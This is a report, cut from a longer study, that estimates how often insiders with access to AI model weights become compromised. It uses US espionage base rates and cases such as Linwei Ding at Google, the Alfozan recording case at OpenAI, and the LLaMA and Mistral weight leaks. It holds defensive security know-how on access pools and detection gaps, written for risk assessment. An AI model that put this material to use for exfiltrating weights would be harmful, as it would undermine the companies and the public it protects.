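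The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how few people should be authorised to access model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to something like the low tens, while others said that so large a reduction was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. A company that met the stricter target could still have a much larger access pool, because people without authorisation may also be able to reach the weights.

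An outside analyst can use staffing figures to set rough limits on how many people can reach the weights. In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or closely related jobs. At a company with 2,000 employees, the same share would be 104 people. The people who administer the storage and keys for the weights would presumably be a fraction of those 104, plus some infrastructure engineers.

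### A worked count

Suppose a company with 2,000 employees reports that 50 people have access to its weights. That figure is correct for people who can read the files at any time. An analyst who asks about the other groups might get the following hypothetical numbers.

| Group | People in the group | Not already counted |
|---|---|---|
| Can read the weight files at any time | 50 | 50 |
| Can request temporary access | 120 | 80 |
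| Administer storage or keys | 30 | 20 |
| Can change the code that guards the weights | 60 | 35 |
| Contractors missing from the staff lists | 15 | 15 |
| Cloud staff who could extract the weights alone | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 315 | 240 |

The access pool is 240 people, nearly five times the reported number. At a yearly rate of 1 in 10,000 per person, the chance of at least one compromised person over five years rises from 2.5% to 11%. Adding up the groups without removing duplicates would give 315 people and a 15% chance.

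The number of cloud staff is the least certain entry. If the hardware protections hold and nobody at the cloud company could extract the weights alone, the pool is 200 people and the chance is 9.5%. If 400 people there could extract them alone, the pool is 600 and the chance is 26%. An analyst who thinks cloud technicians have a different rate of compromise from the developer's engineers, for example because the technicians know less about what the machines hold, can give each group its own rate.

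### Common errors

Total headcount is a poor substitute for the number of people who can reach the weights, though analysts are tempted to use it because companies publish it. In the example, it would give 2,000 people and a 63% chance, most of it from employees with no access to the weights. It would also leave out the contractors and the cloud staff. Even with a rate measured across whole workforces, the result is the chance that somebody at the company is compromised, and that person may not have access to the weights.

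Access systems record accounts, which don't correspond exactly to people. An engineer may have an ordinary account, an administrator's account and several more for automated jobs, so counting accounts can overstate the number of people. It can also understate the number, because a shared account appears once however many people know the password. The pool should include everyone who can control an automated account with access to the weights, rather than the account itself, and anyone who directs an AI agent with such access.

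Extra copies of the weights are easy to overlook. Training produces intermediate versions of a model, and a company may also keep backups, retired models, variants without the usual safety training and a copy at each cloud provider. Each copy can have its own access list, and n has to include everyone on any of these lists. RAND warned that thieves can still take the weights from a less secure copy when the rest of the system is well protected. From its second security level up, RAND considers it critical to gather all copies into a limited number of monitored systems. A company that has not done this may be unable to determine n.

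A count taken on one day misses people who had access earlier, and the error can be large where permissions expire quickly. If 120 people can request access and each has it on one working day in twenty, only about six have it on any given day. The log of approved requests lists everyone who had access during the period, but it omits people who could have requested it and never did. To calculate person-years, the company needs the dates when each person gained and lost the ability to get access, including people who have since left or changed teams.

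## What government espionage cases say about the rate

AI companies are too young, and have made too few cases public, for analysts to estimate a yearly rate of compromise per person (r) from them, so the rate has to come from another field. Government espionage is a useful source because researchers have catalogued the cases for decades and officials count the people with access to secrets. The resulting rate is below one in a million per year. Rates from two secret organisations of the Second World War are several hundred times higher, and the choice of r depends mostly on which of these groups an AI company resembles.

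### Herbig's count of American spies

The fullest public count is in Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), written for the US Defense Department's research centre on personnel security. It describes 209 American citizens who committed espionage-related offences. Of these, 68 started between 1947 and 1979, 74 in the 1980s, and 67 from 1990 onwards.

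Her material came from press reports, biographies, books on espionage and other researchers' collections of cases. The centre also searched several agencies' classified files for missing details, but the report uses only unclassified information. Besides people convicted of espionage, the report includes people who defected, died or received immunity, if the evidence against them was clear, and people who pleaded guilty to a lesser charge such as mishandling documents. It also includes unregistered agents of a foreign government who gathered information for that government.

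These rules suit the estimate fairly well, because a compromised insider, as defined here, only has to intend a theft, and Herbig includes failed attempts. The authorities stopped 19 of the 67 recent offenders before they had passed anything, often because the supposed foreign buyer was an undercover FBI agent. But the rules are somewhat too broad, since about a fifth of the recent group did something other than pass national security secrets to a foreign government, such as leaking to journalists or breaking export controls.

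### The number of clearance holders

To turn the count into a rate, we need the number of people who could have offended. The obvious choice is the number of Americans with a security clearance, which is official permission to see classified information. According to the Federation of American Scientists, which follows government secrecy, the first full count found that 4,266,091 people held clearances on 1 October 2010. An official estimate from 2009 was more than a million too low.

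The total then reached 5.1 million in 2013 and fell to 4.25 million in 2015, as the Federation of American Scientists reported in *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*. It was just over 4 million at the end of fiscal year 2016 (Federation of American Scientists, 2018). The only figure for the early part of Herbig's period is an estimate of 3.2 million for 1993, which the Federation cited in *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*.

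Herbig's 67 recent offenders began offending during a 26-year period, or about 2.6 a year. In a population of four million, that is a yearly rate of 0.64 per million, or about 1 in 1.6 million. With 3.2 million people the rate would be 0.81 per million, and with 5.1 million it would be 0.51.

The official totals include people who have passed the vetting but currently have no access to classified information. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) counted 4.24 million eligible people, of whom 2.95 million had access. Dividing by the smaller number gives 0.87 per million. The figures may also contain mistakes. The Government Accountability Office's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) examined 305 clearance statistics from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and found 63% of them inaccurate or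 incomplete. Even so, the number of clearance holders is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of two, whereas the number of spies could be.

### Offenders without clearances

Of the 67 recent offenders, 29 held no clearance when they began. The recent group includes a taekwondo instructor, a truck driver and a pizza parlour clerk. Counting such people in a rate per clearance holder repeats the mismatch in Grimes's figure for PRISM. Excluding the 29 and one person whose clearance status is unknown leaves 37 offenders and lowers the rate to 0.36 per million.

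That correction goes slightly too far, because some of the 29 had been insiders. Herbig lists how each of them got hold of information:

| How they got the information | Offenders since 1990 |
|---|---|
| Passed unclassified information | 11 |
| Passed restricted but unclassified information | 5 |
| Had lost their clearance and used what they remembered or had kept | 6 |
| Relied on an accomplice's access or memory | 5 |
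| Stole classified information | 1 |
| Falsely claimed to have access | 1 |

The six former clearance holders belong in a rate for insiders. One of them, Robert Hoffman, had retired from the US Navy and wrote down submarine secrets from memory for what he thought was Russian intelligence. Adding the six brings the rate to 0.41 per million. Most of the accomplices add no further insiders, since the person whose access they used is usually already counted.

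The level of clearance makes a larger difference. Among the recent offenders, 26 held a Top Secret clearance and 11 held a Secret one, although far more people hold the lower level. Based on the 2019 headcounts, the rate is 0.72 per million for Top Secret, about five times the 0.15 per million for the lower levels. People with access to more valuable secrets may be more tempted, or foreign services and investigators may both focus on them more. Either way, an average over all clearance holders probably understates the rate among the few whose access is most valuable.

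### Taylor and Snow's estimate

Taylor and Snow (1997), in *Cold war spies*, gave an older figure that still circulates, that fewer than 0.001% of people with access to classified information ever commit treason. In a note, they derive it from the 1980s, when about three million Americans held clearances and about 30 faced espionage charges.

Thirty in three million is 0.001%, but that figure covers ten years, so the yearly rate is one in a million. Using 0.001% as the yearly rate would overstate it tenfold. The word "ever" is also misleading, because 0.001% is about three times too low for someone who holds a clearance for thirty years.

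The figure of 30 also looks too low. Taylor and Snow's own appendix lists more than fifty people who began spying in the 1980s, and Herbig now counts 74, of whom 50 held clearances. Those 50 give a rate of 1.7 per million per year, more than four times the rate for clearance holders since 1990. Many of the extra offenders were young servicemen who hoped to make money and were quickly caught. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) calls the 1980s the "decade of the unsuccessful spy". Unsuccessful spies still count towards r because they were willing to spy.

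### Why the rate is a floor

All these figures count only publicly identified spies. Herbig and Wiskoff say that government records contain more cases. Sometimes the authorities identify a spy but do not prosecute, because a trial would reveal secrets.

Some of the variation in the rate of public cases also reflects changes in the law and its enforcement. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 created a special court that could authorise wiretaps in secret, and prosecutors could use the resulting evidence at trial. Taylor and Snow found that 23% of detected spies before 1978 were caught on their first attempt, compared with 38% afterwards. Herbig and Wiskoff attribute part of the threefold rise in public cases in the 1980s to new laws and greater willingness to prosecute.

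A case can become public decades after the spy was recruited. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, while she was a graduate student. She worked as a lawyer for several American government agencies and recruited Ana Montes, the spy Nevo used as an example. Prosecutors obtained a secret indictment of Velazquez in 2004 and unsealed it only in 2013, so a count made in 2012 would have left her out.

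Repeated vetting does not catch every spy. According to Herbig and Wiskoff, at least six Americans kept their clearances after being screened again while they were spying.

Herbig also recorded how long each person spied:

| Length of spying | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Less than 1 year | 20% | 13% | 21% |
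| 1 to 4.9 years | 34% | 22% | 33% |
| 5 years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

She found the decline in long careers encouraging. Some of it may be real, but the 2015 cutoff exaggerates it. Nobody who began spying after 2010 could have had a known five-year career by then, and the table omits spies who were still undetected. Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers, a State Department analyst and his wife, spied for Cuba for thirty years before their arrest in 2009. A couple who started in 1990 and lasted as long would have been caught in 2020, too late to appear in the table.

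Long spying careers also mean that more spies are active at any moment than start in a year. Herbig and Wiskoff's count of known active spies peaked at 35 in 1985. Among about three million clearance holders, that would be one in 86,000, although some of the 35 held no clearance. This matters to a company that already has a large staff, because r excludes anyone who is already compromised.

### How large the under-detection factor might be

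An analyst can account for undiscovered cases by multiplying the rate of discovered cases by an under-detection factor. No study gives a reliable value for this factor, but two comparisons suggest how wide the range of plausible values is.

The lower factor, about 1.2, comes from the growth of the Defense Department's database. Wood and Wiskoff (1992), in *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II*, found 117 spies for 1945 to 1990. Herbig's report has 142 who began between 1947 and 1989, 21% more for a slightly shorter period. Some of the increase comes from broader rules and newly available material. The factor still seems too small, because it covers only cases that have since become public.

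The other comparison uses the Soviet Union's own messages. In a project called Venona, American codebreakers deciphered some of the cables between Soviet intelligence officers in the United States and Moscow during World War II. Herbig and Wiskoff report that the deciphered cables contain the code names of some 350 cooperating Americans. Taylor and Snow, who listed only people the government had charged with spying, include 13 who began spying by 1945, so the ratio is about 27 to 1.

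A factor of 27 is probably too high for recent decades. Some of the people behind the code names may have had no secrets of their own to pass. Prosecutors in the 1940s also had weaker tools, because they could not use the Venona evidence in court without revealing that the government had broken the code. Taylor and Snow mention William Weisband, a known spy at the National Security Agency whom the government charged only with failing to appear before a grand jury. But the codebreakers read only part of the traffic, and other countries were spying too.

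Multiplying 0.64 per million by 27 gives 17 per million, or about 1 in 58,000 per year. Multiplying by 10 instead would give about 1 in 155,000.

The average may also be too low for people who guard something valuable. Most clearance holders are never targeted, because what they know is of little use to a foreign service. Suppose, for illustration, that one clearance holder in a hundred has secrets worth pursuing and that all the offenders come from this group. The group's rate would then be 64 per million, before any allowance for undiscovered spies. The real concentration must be weaker than that, if only because more than half of the recent offenders volunteered.

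### Los Alamos

A small secret project that a foreign service has singled out does not have this problem of dilution. The best-known example is Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico where the Manhattan Project designed the first atomic bombs. Historians have identified four people there who passed secrets to the Soviet Union:

- **Klaus Fuchs**, a German-born physicist who came with the British delegation. Deciphered cables led to his arrest in 1950.
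- **David Greenglass**, an army machinist and the brother-in-law of the Soviet agent Julius Rosenberg. Investigators reached him through Fuchs's courier later that year.
- **Theodore Hall**, a nineteen-year-old physicist who offered his help to the Soviets. The FBI suspected him by the early 1950s, but his role became public only in the 1990s and he never faced charges.
- **Oscar Seborer**, an army engineer. His name did not become public until 2019.

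The public count therefore stood at two for more than forty years and took almost 75 years to reach four.

The size of the workforce is less certain than the number of spies. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) used a once-secret personnel report to graph employment by site, and put Los Alamos at "a couple thousand people at most". That figure covers contractors' employees and leaves out soldiers such as Greenglass and Seborer. If the laboratory averaged 2,000 to 4,000 staff over the two and a half years from spring 1943 to autumn 1945, it accumulated 5,000 to 10,000 person-years. Four spies then give a rate of 4 to 8 in 10,000 per year, about 600 to 1,250 times the clearance-holder rate.

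A rate estimated from only four spies is imprecise. Finding four is statistically compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from about one to ten under the same conditions.

The rate also mixes the risk that a new person is already a spy on arrival with the risk that someone becomes one after joining. Fuchs is an example of the first, because he was already a Soviet source when he left Britain. Hall started spying after he joined the laboratory. Greenglass probably did too, although Taylor and Snow date his spying from 1940, four years before he arrived. Seborer's start date is less clear. Counting only Hall and Greenglass would halve the yearly rate to between 2 and 4 in 10,000.

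The choice of denominator matters even more here than for clearance holders. Wellerstein estimated that about half a million people worked on the Manhattan Project before the end of the war, four times the peak workforce of 125,310, because construction workers came and went so quickly. Four spies among half a million people is 8 in a million, but most of those people built or ran factories in Tennessee and Washington state and could not have described the bomb. Among the few thousand people at Los Alamos, the rate is about one in a thousand.

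### The Office of Strategic Services

The Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the wartime American intelligence agency and a forerunner of the CIA, existed from June 1942 to the end of September 1945 and had nearly 13,000 staff at its peak in late 1944. Historians have used deciphered cables, Soviet archives and the testimony of defectors to identify between about a dozen and twenty Soviet sources on its staff. One was Duncan Lee, an aide to the agency's director, William Donovan. Elizabeth Bentley, a courier for the Soviets, named Lee to the FBI in 1945, but he never faced charges.

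The OSS would have accumulated about 43,000 person-years if it had been at its peak size throughout its existence, and about half as many if it had grown steadily from nothing. The rate is then roughly 3 to 9 in 10,000 per year, close to the figure for Los Alamos.

Many of these sources had Communist ties before the OSS hired them. The figure therefore mainly reflects how many such people an organisation takes in when it hires thousands in a hurry, and is weaker evidence of how often loyal staff change sides.

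The table shows what each rate would mean for the access pool of 240 people in the worked count, over five years.

| Basis for the rate | Rate per million per year | Chance of at least one compromised insider |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders since 1990 who held a clearance | 0.36 | 0.04% |
| All offenders since 1990 | 0.64 | 0.08% |
| Offenders of the 1980s who held a clearance | 1.7 | 0.2% |
| All offenders since 1990, multiplied by 27 | 17 | 2% |
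| OSS | 300–900 | 30–66% |
| Los Alamos | 400–800 | 38–62% |

Only the rates for clearance holders need an under-detection factor. The figures for Los Alamos and the OSS already include spies whom the authorities missed or never charged, so applying the factor to them would count those spies twice.

### The bias in choosing infiltrated projects

Los Alamos and the OSS appear in this comparison because they are famous for having had spies. Hagen's objection to Grimes's choice of cases applies here too. A fair sample would include every organisation that a hostile service tried to infiltrate, counting zero spies for those where it failed, but nobody has compiled such a list.

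This bias could be large. If Los Alamos was one of, say, ten comparable projects and the other nine had no spies, the rate for all ten together would be 4 to 8 in 100,000, a tenth of the rate for Los Alamos alone. But the bias may be smaller than it seems, because the cables and archives that exposed the wartime spies are unusual. Other projects may have had spies who remain unknown because the adversary has kept its files closed.

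### Which group a frontier AI company resembles

One reason to base the estimate on Los Alamos is that a few hundred people can access model weights that a rival state would value enormously, which gives that state good reason to target them. Another is that AI companies vet their staff less thoroughly than the government vets clearance holders. Los Alamos had at least four spies despite its fences, guards and censored mail.

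High salaries may not do much to prevent espionage. Herbig found that 68% of offenders since 1990 received no payment and that money was a motive for only 28%. Hall spied partly because he feared an American monopoly on the atomic bomb. An engineer who fears that one company or country will control advanced AI could reason the same way.

The main argument against the comparison is that the 1940s were exceptionally good years for Soviet recruiters. According to Herbig and Wiskoff, the Depression and the rise of fascism drew idealistic Americans to communism, and the wartime alliance then made the Soviet Union respectable. Membership of the American Communist Party grew sevenfold in the 1930s, which gave recruiters a ready supply of sympathisers. The number of Americans spying for the Soviets rose from several dozen to several hundred during the war, then fell sharply after 1945, when Bentley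 and a Soviet cipher clerk in Canada told the authorities what they knew. No foreign power has a comparable following among AI engineers today, so a rate from those years probably overstates the risk at an AI company.

The clearance-holder rate is too low for a company's access pool. It averages over millions of people whom no foreign intelligence service has reason to approach. It also covers only American citizens, while AI companies hire from all over the world. Herbig's rules would have excluded Fuchs, the most important of the Los Alamos spies, because he was a British subject. The rate also leaves out most employees who take secrets to a competitor or to a new company of their own. Trade-secret cases cover those employees better.

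An AI company's rate therefore probably lies between the two. Multiplying the clearance-holder rate by 27 gives about 2 in 100,000 per year, and spreading the Los Alamos spies over ten similar projects gives 4 to 8 in 100,000. Both corrections are too uncertain for their rough agreement to count as confirmation, but together they make 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 per year a reasonable range for espionage for a foreign state. For the pool of 240 people, that is a 1.2% to 11% chance over five years. A company with evidence of a determined campaign to recruit its staff should also run the calculation with the Los Alamos rate.

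## Theft cases at Google, OpenAI and other AI companies

No public case shows an employee of an AI company stealing the weights of a leading model. Employees accused by prosecutors or companies took, or allegedly took, documents, code or recordings of meetings. Two sets of weights have leaked, both through people outside the developer who already had a copy.

The facts are also better established in some cases than in others. A jury has convicted Linwei Ding, formerly of Google. Abdulrahman Alfozan, formerly of OpenAI, faces a criminal charge that prosecutors have yet to prove, and several other accusations come only from companies suing former employees.

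### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), prosecutors said he began stealing three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him. If that is right, a background check when Google hired him would have found no sign of the theft.

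The US Department of Justice's January 2026 press release, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, gives the fullest account of what Ding took. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential information to a personal account. The pages described Google's custom AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. A competitor could use these pages to learn how to build machines for training a large model, but they contained no model.

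Ding meant to use the material in business. Around June 2022 he was in talks to become chief technology officer of the company that was trying to recruit him. By early 2023 he was setting up his own company in China and acting as its chief executive. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

Google took about nineteen months to discover Linwei Ding's first thefts. According to the 2024 indictment, the company noticed some of his newer uploads in early December 2023 and questioned him. He said he had uploaded the files to keep a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted them. Google found the earlier copying only when it searched his past activity at the end of the month, after learning that he had presented himself at an investor event in Beijing as the head of a start-up. By then he had downloaded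 the stolen files to his own computer and, less than two weeks later, resigned.

The judge called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That makes the nineteen months more worrying, because Google might never have noticed a careful thief with no start-up to promote.

At trial, Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets, because Google had let thousands of its employees open them. The jury convicted him on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the defendant intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would. Prosecutors' evidence for this included his application to a government "talent plan" in Shanghai, in which he wrote that he would help China reach the international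 level in computing infrastructure. They also said he intended to assist two organisations controlled by the Chinese government.

Ding's lawyers asked the judge, Vince Chhabria, to acquit him on every count for lack of proof. Chhabria acquitted him on the seven espionage counts on 20 August. Reuters reported that the judge found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the verdict on trade secrets.

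Ding was sentenced to 12 months in prison, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Earlier reports, from August, describe him as awaiting sentence. The maximum was ten years for each trade-secret count. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction.

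In October the US State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and on MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had given it seed money in exchange for a stake. It also sanctioned three companies linked to MiraclePlus. The department said Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft of trade secrets. No court has tested that finding. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

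Because of the acquittal, Ding is currently classed as a trade-secret thief working for himself, and the estimate would not include him among people who spied for a state. If the appeal restores the espionage charges, he would belong in both groups. Either way, his case shows that an employee can become willing to steal after years of ordinary work.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan and the recordings at OpenAI

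Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found a hidden recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco on about 30 September 2026. OpenAI determined that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to attend the meetings there. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

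News organisations differ in how they describe one of the camera images, which dates from 5 October, after the first recorder was found. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) says it shows the former OpenAI engineer planting a device, while The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* says it shows him looking at the place where one had been.

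That recorder stayed in place for two days, but prosecutors now say investigators found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, running through September 2026, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). At least one involved representatives of a foreign government, and many may contain trade secrets. Some came with AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had allegedly sorted by date and content. If this is accurate, the recording probably went on for much longer than two days before anyone at OpenAI noticed.

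OpenAI said it had no indication that he took model weights. A meeting recording cannot contain weights, but a listener could learn from it who has access or how a company plans to change its security.

It is unclear who was supposed to benefit. Prosecutors have described a good deal of contact with Saudi Arabia:

- Alfozan exchanged messages with a member of the royal family about the kingdom's AI projects, and with representatives of its communications ministry. In May 2026 the royal told him that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the US did, and he agreed.
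- He had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, three days after his arrest. His wife and infant son left without him, on business-class tickets that a Saudi military official had bought, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026).
- The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his whole bail, whatever the amount.

These contacts would also fit an engineer planning to take a job in his own country. Prosecutors have used them mainly to argue that he might flee, which is a different question from whether he recorded anything for Saudi Arabia. He is charged with intercepting conversations, or trying to, but not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent.

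On 19 October, magistrate judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held, finding a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). On 24 November, Tse allowed his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to presume their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). On 25 November, they asked the court to revoke his release, and the court set a hearing for 3 December. His lawyer says he has complied with all the conditions of his release.

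An analyst listing cases should therefore record this one as an open charge and leave the beneficiary blank. Prosecutors have not charged Saudi espionage, so the list should not assume it. The case still belongs on the list because there is camera footage and, if the filings are right, a large collection of recordings.

### Other charges and lawsuits

In another case involving Google, federal prosecutors in February 2026 charged three Silicon Valley engineers, Samaneh Ghandali, her sister Soroor and her husband Mohammadjavad Khosravi, with conspiring to steal trade secrets. The sisters had worked at Google. Prosecutors allege that the group took hundreds of files from Google and other companies, including material on processor security and cryptography, and that some of it reached Iran. Google's security systems had flagged Samaneh Ghandali's activity in August 2023, and the company cut off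 her access. These remain allegations, and they concern phone chips rather than model weights or the training of AI models.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. Li was an early member of the technical staff and had helped to develop Grok, the company's chatbot. xAI alleged that he copied confidential files about Grok's technology in July, shortly before resigning to join OpenAI, and that it found out less than three weeks later from a review of its security logs. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. These are civil claims, for which xAI would need to meet a lower standard of proof than a prosecutor.

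The following month xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to obtain its secrets. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 the judge dismissed xAI's complaint but allowed an amended one. She found that xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the employees to steal or used what they took. An employee may take files to impress a new employer that never asked for them, so a suspicious departure is weak evidence that a competitor recruited the employee to steal.

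In September 2025, Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, sued its competitor Mercor and a former employee who had moved there. It accused him of stealing more than a hundred documents about customers and strategy.

In several of these cases, the alleged theft happened as the person was preparing to leave. Ding was discussing another job when he started copying files, and xAI and Scale AI accuse people who were leaving for a competitor. The rate of compromise is therefore unlikely to be constant over a person's time at a company, and may rise sharply in the last months, when the employee has something to gain by taking files and less to lose if caught. Companies with high turnover would have more of these periods for the same number of person-years.

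### The weights that leaked

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023. It sent the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and anyone could download them. Nobody has publicly identified the person responsible. The most likely source is an approved researcher or someone with access to a researcher's copy.

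In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Users soon noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral's best model. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was a compressed version of an older Mistral model and blamed the leak on "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. He did not demand its removal and suggested only that the uploader credit Mistral.

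Both leaks made the weights public. Neither looks like an attempt to make money or help a government, and Mensch attributed the Mistral leak to enthusiasm. The leakers are closer to the employee in RAND's example who thinks AI should be free for all than to a spy. Such a person is also the easiest to detect, because the stolen weights appear in public within days.

The leakers did not need to defeat any protection, because the developer had already sent the files to them or to their employer. The weights were also small enough to handle easily. The whole LLaMA family was about 220 gigabytes, which is far less than a frontier model today and fits on an ordinary hard drive. These leaks are therefore poor evidence of how often an insider could get weights out of a company that guards them.

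The theft cases are better evidence on whom to count. The access pool should include everyone who can open a copy of the weights delivered to a customer, outside tester or business partner, but not customers who only send requests to a model. Meta's pool grew with each application for access it approved, and counting only Meta's staff would have missed the probable source of the leak.

### Small pools and large ones

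In the table of cases below, "pool" means the people who could have taken the same material. This group may be much larger than the group who could access the company's weights.

| Case | Material | Weights? | Likely pool | Status of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Documents on chips and data-centre software | No | Large: thousands of staff, according to his lawyers | Conviction for trade-secret theft, under appeal |
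| Alfozan, OpenAI | Recordings of meetings | No indication | Large: people who could enter that part of the building | Criminal charge |
| Ghandali and others, Google | Files on processor security | No | Probably medium: engineers on related work | Criminal charge |
| Li, xAI | Confidential files about Grok | Not the main allegation | Probably large: much of the technical staff | Civil allegation |
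| Scale AI's former employee | Customer and strategy documents | No | Probably medium: staff who dealt with customers | Civil allegation |
| LLaMA, Meta | Full weights | Yes | Large and growing: approved outside researchers | Leak confirmed, source unknown |
| Mistral | Compressed weights of an older model | Yes | Probably small: staff at a few early customers | Leak confirmed by the company |

Li is the employee most likely to have also belonged to a small pool of people with access to weights, since someone who helps to develop a model may need them. The lawsuit has not settled whether xAI's systems allowed him to copy them. The offences in the Ding and Alfozan cases did not require access to weights. Ding used documents that many colleagues could open, and Alfozan allegedly recorded meetings he had no permission to attend.

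This pattern could arise simply because far fewer people can reach the weights than can open the documents, even if those people are no more trustworthy than their colleagues and the controls on weights don't work. If 10,000 people can open a set of documents and 240 can reach the weights, the same rate of compromise would produce about 42 document thieves for every person willing to take weights. Even at a rate of 6 in 10,000 per year, in the middle of the range for Los Alamos, a group of 240 people would have a 75% chance of going two years with nobody compromised.

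The known cases also over-represent thieves who draw attention to themselves. Ding pitched to investors in public, and Li was leaving for a direct competitor. An engineer who copied the weights for a foreign government and stayed in the job would do neither, so the theft would be harder to detect.

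## What trade-secret cases say about the rate

Records of trade-secret theft include people like Linwei Ding, whom the espionage rate mostly leaves out. But they don't show how many others could have stolen secrets but didn't, so they don't give a rate directly. The few accusations at AI companies, divided by the total years their staff have worked there, suggest a rate of roughly 1 in 10,000 per person per year. The true figure could easily be ten times lower or several times higher.

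### Nowrasteh's count of spies

The broadest public count is in Nowrasteh's *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (2021), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He identified 1,485 people who committed espionage or a related crime on American soil from 1990 to 2019. Firms were the victims of 242 of them (16.3%).

More than half of the 1,485 people (815) broke arms-export law, which is not espionage in the ordinary sense. Of those, 281 supplied buyers in Mexico, probably drug cartels and other criminals. Nowrasteh included them to avoid being selective, and gave many of his results both with and without them. His "commercial espionage" category covers 1,083 people, but 687 of them were arms exporters, so it greatly overstates how many stole from companies. The relevant group is the 240 people whose main offence was economic espionage or a trade-secret crime.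 Prosecutions under the law covering these offences began in 1996, so the average is about ten people a year.

Nowrasteh put the yearly chance of being an identified spy at 1 in 13.1 million for native-born Americans and 1 in 2.2 million for foreign-born people. Neither figure can serve as r, because he divided by the whole population, including children and retired people. He also added foreign visitors, so a tourist's arrival counts as much as a resident's whole year. This suits his purpose of judging immigration policy. For the 240 people in the worked count's access pool, the native-born rate would give a chance of about 1 in 11,000 over five years. That is far too low, because hardly anyone in the denominator had access to a secret they could steal.

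The numerator is also a problem because prosecutions follow the government's priorities. Nowrasteh counted 17 Chinese-born spies from 1990 to 2003 and 167 from 2004 to 2019. In 2018 the Justice Department set up a China Initiative to find and prosecute more. By contrast, prosecutors rarely charged anyone with spying for Israel in the mid-1990s, although the government believed such spying was significant. The sixfold gap between the foreign-born and native-born rates therefore depends partly on where investigators looked. A company that used it to rate its own engineers would copy those priorities into its estimate.

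### Who steals, and how often leavers take data

Most trade-secret thieves are people the company knows. ASIS International's *The Usual Suspects* covers all 102 successful American prosecutions from 1996 to 2014 and finds that 83.3% of the suspects were insiders. *A Statistical Analysis of Trade Secret Litigation in Federal Courts* (Snyder, Sapoznikow and colleagues, 2010) examined 394 written decisions and found that the accused was an employee or business partner in over 85% of them. The law firm Littler puts the figure for state courts at 93%.

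These percentages describe discovered thefts. They would be the same whether one employee in a hundred or one in ten million stole something each year, so they don't help set r.

The sources also have a stake in the subject, since ASIS is an association of security professionals and Snyder and colleagues were lawyers who handle trade-secret disputes. Their counts come from court records that others can check, so their stake matters less than it does in surveys of departing employees. Companies that sell monitoring software often sponsor such surveys and benefit from a high figure. A survey may also count saving a contact list or a sample of one's own work as taking data, which is very different from stealing model weights.

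Court records contain some information about leavers, but not the share who steal. In the ASIS study, 22.4% of insiders had stolen while employed and were caught after they left, but nobody counted the people who left the same companies without stealing anything. A very rough estimate is possible for OpenAI. If its staff left at about 18% a year, the rate implied by SignalFire's data, about 1,700 people have left since the start of 2023. One public accusation by OpenAI against a leaver would then be a rate of about 1 in 1,700 departures.

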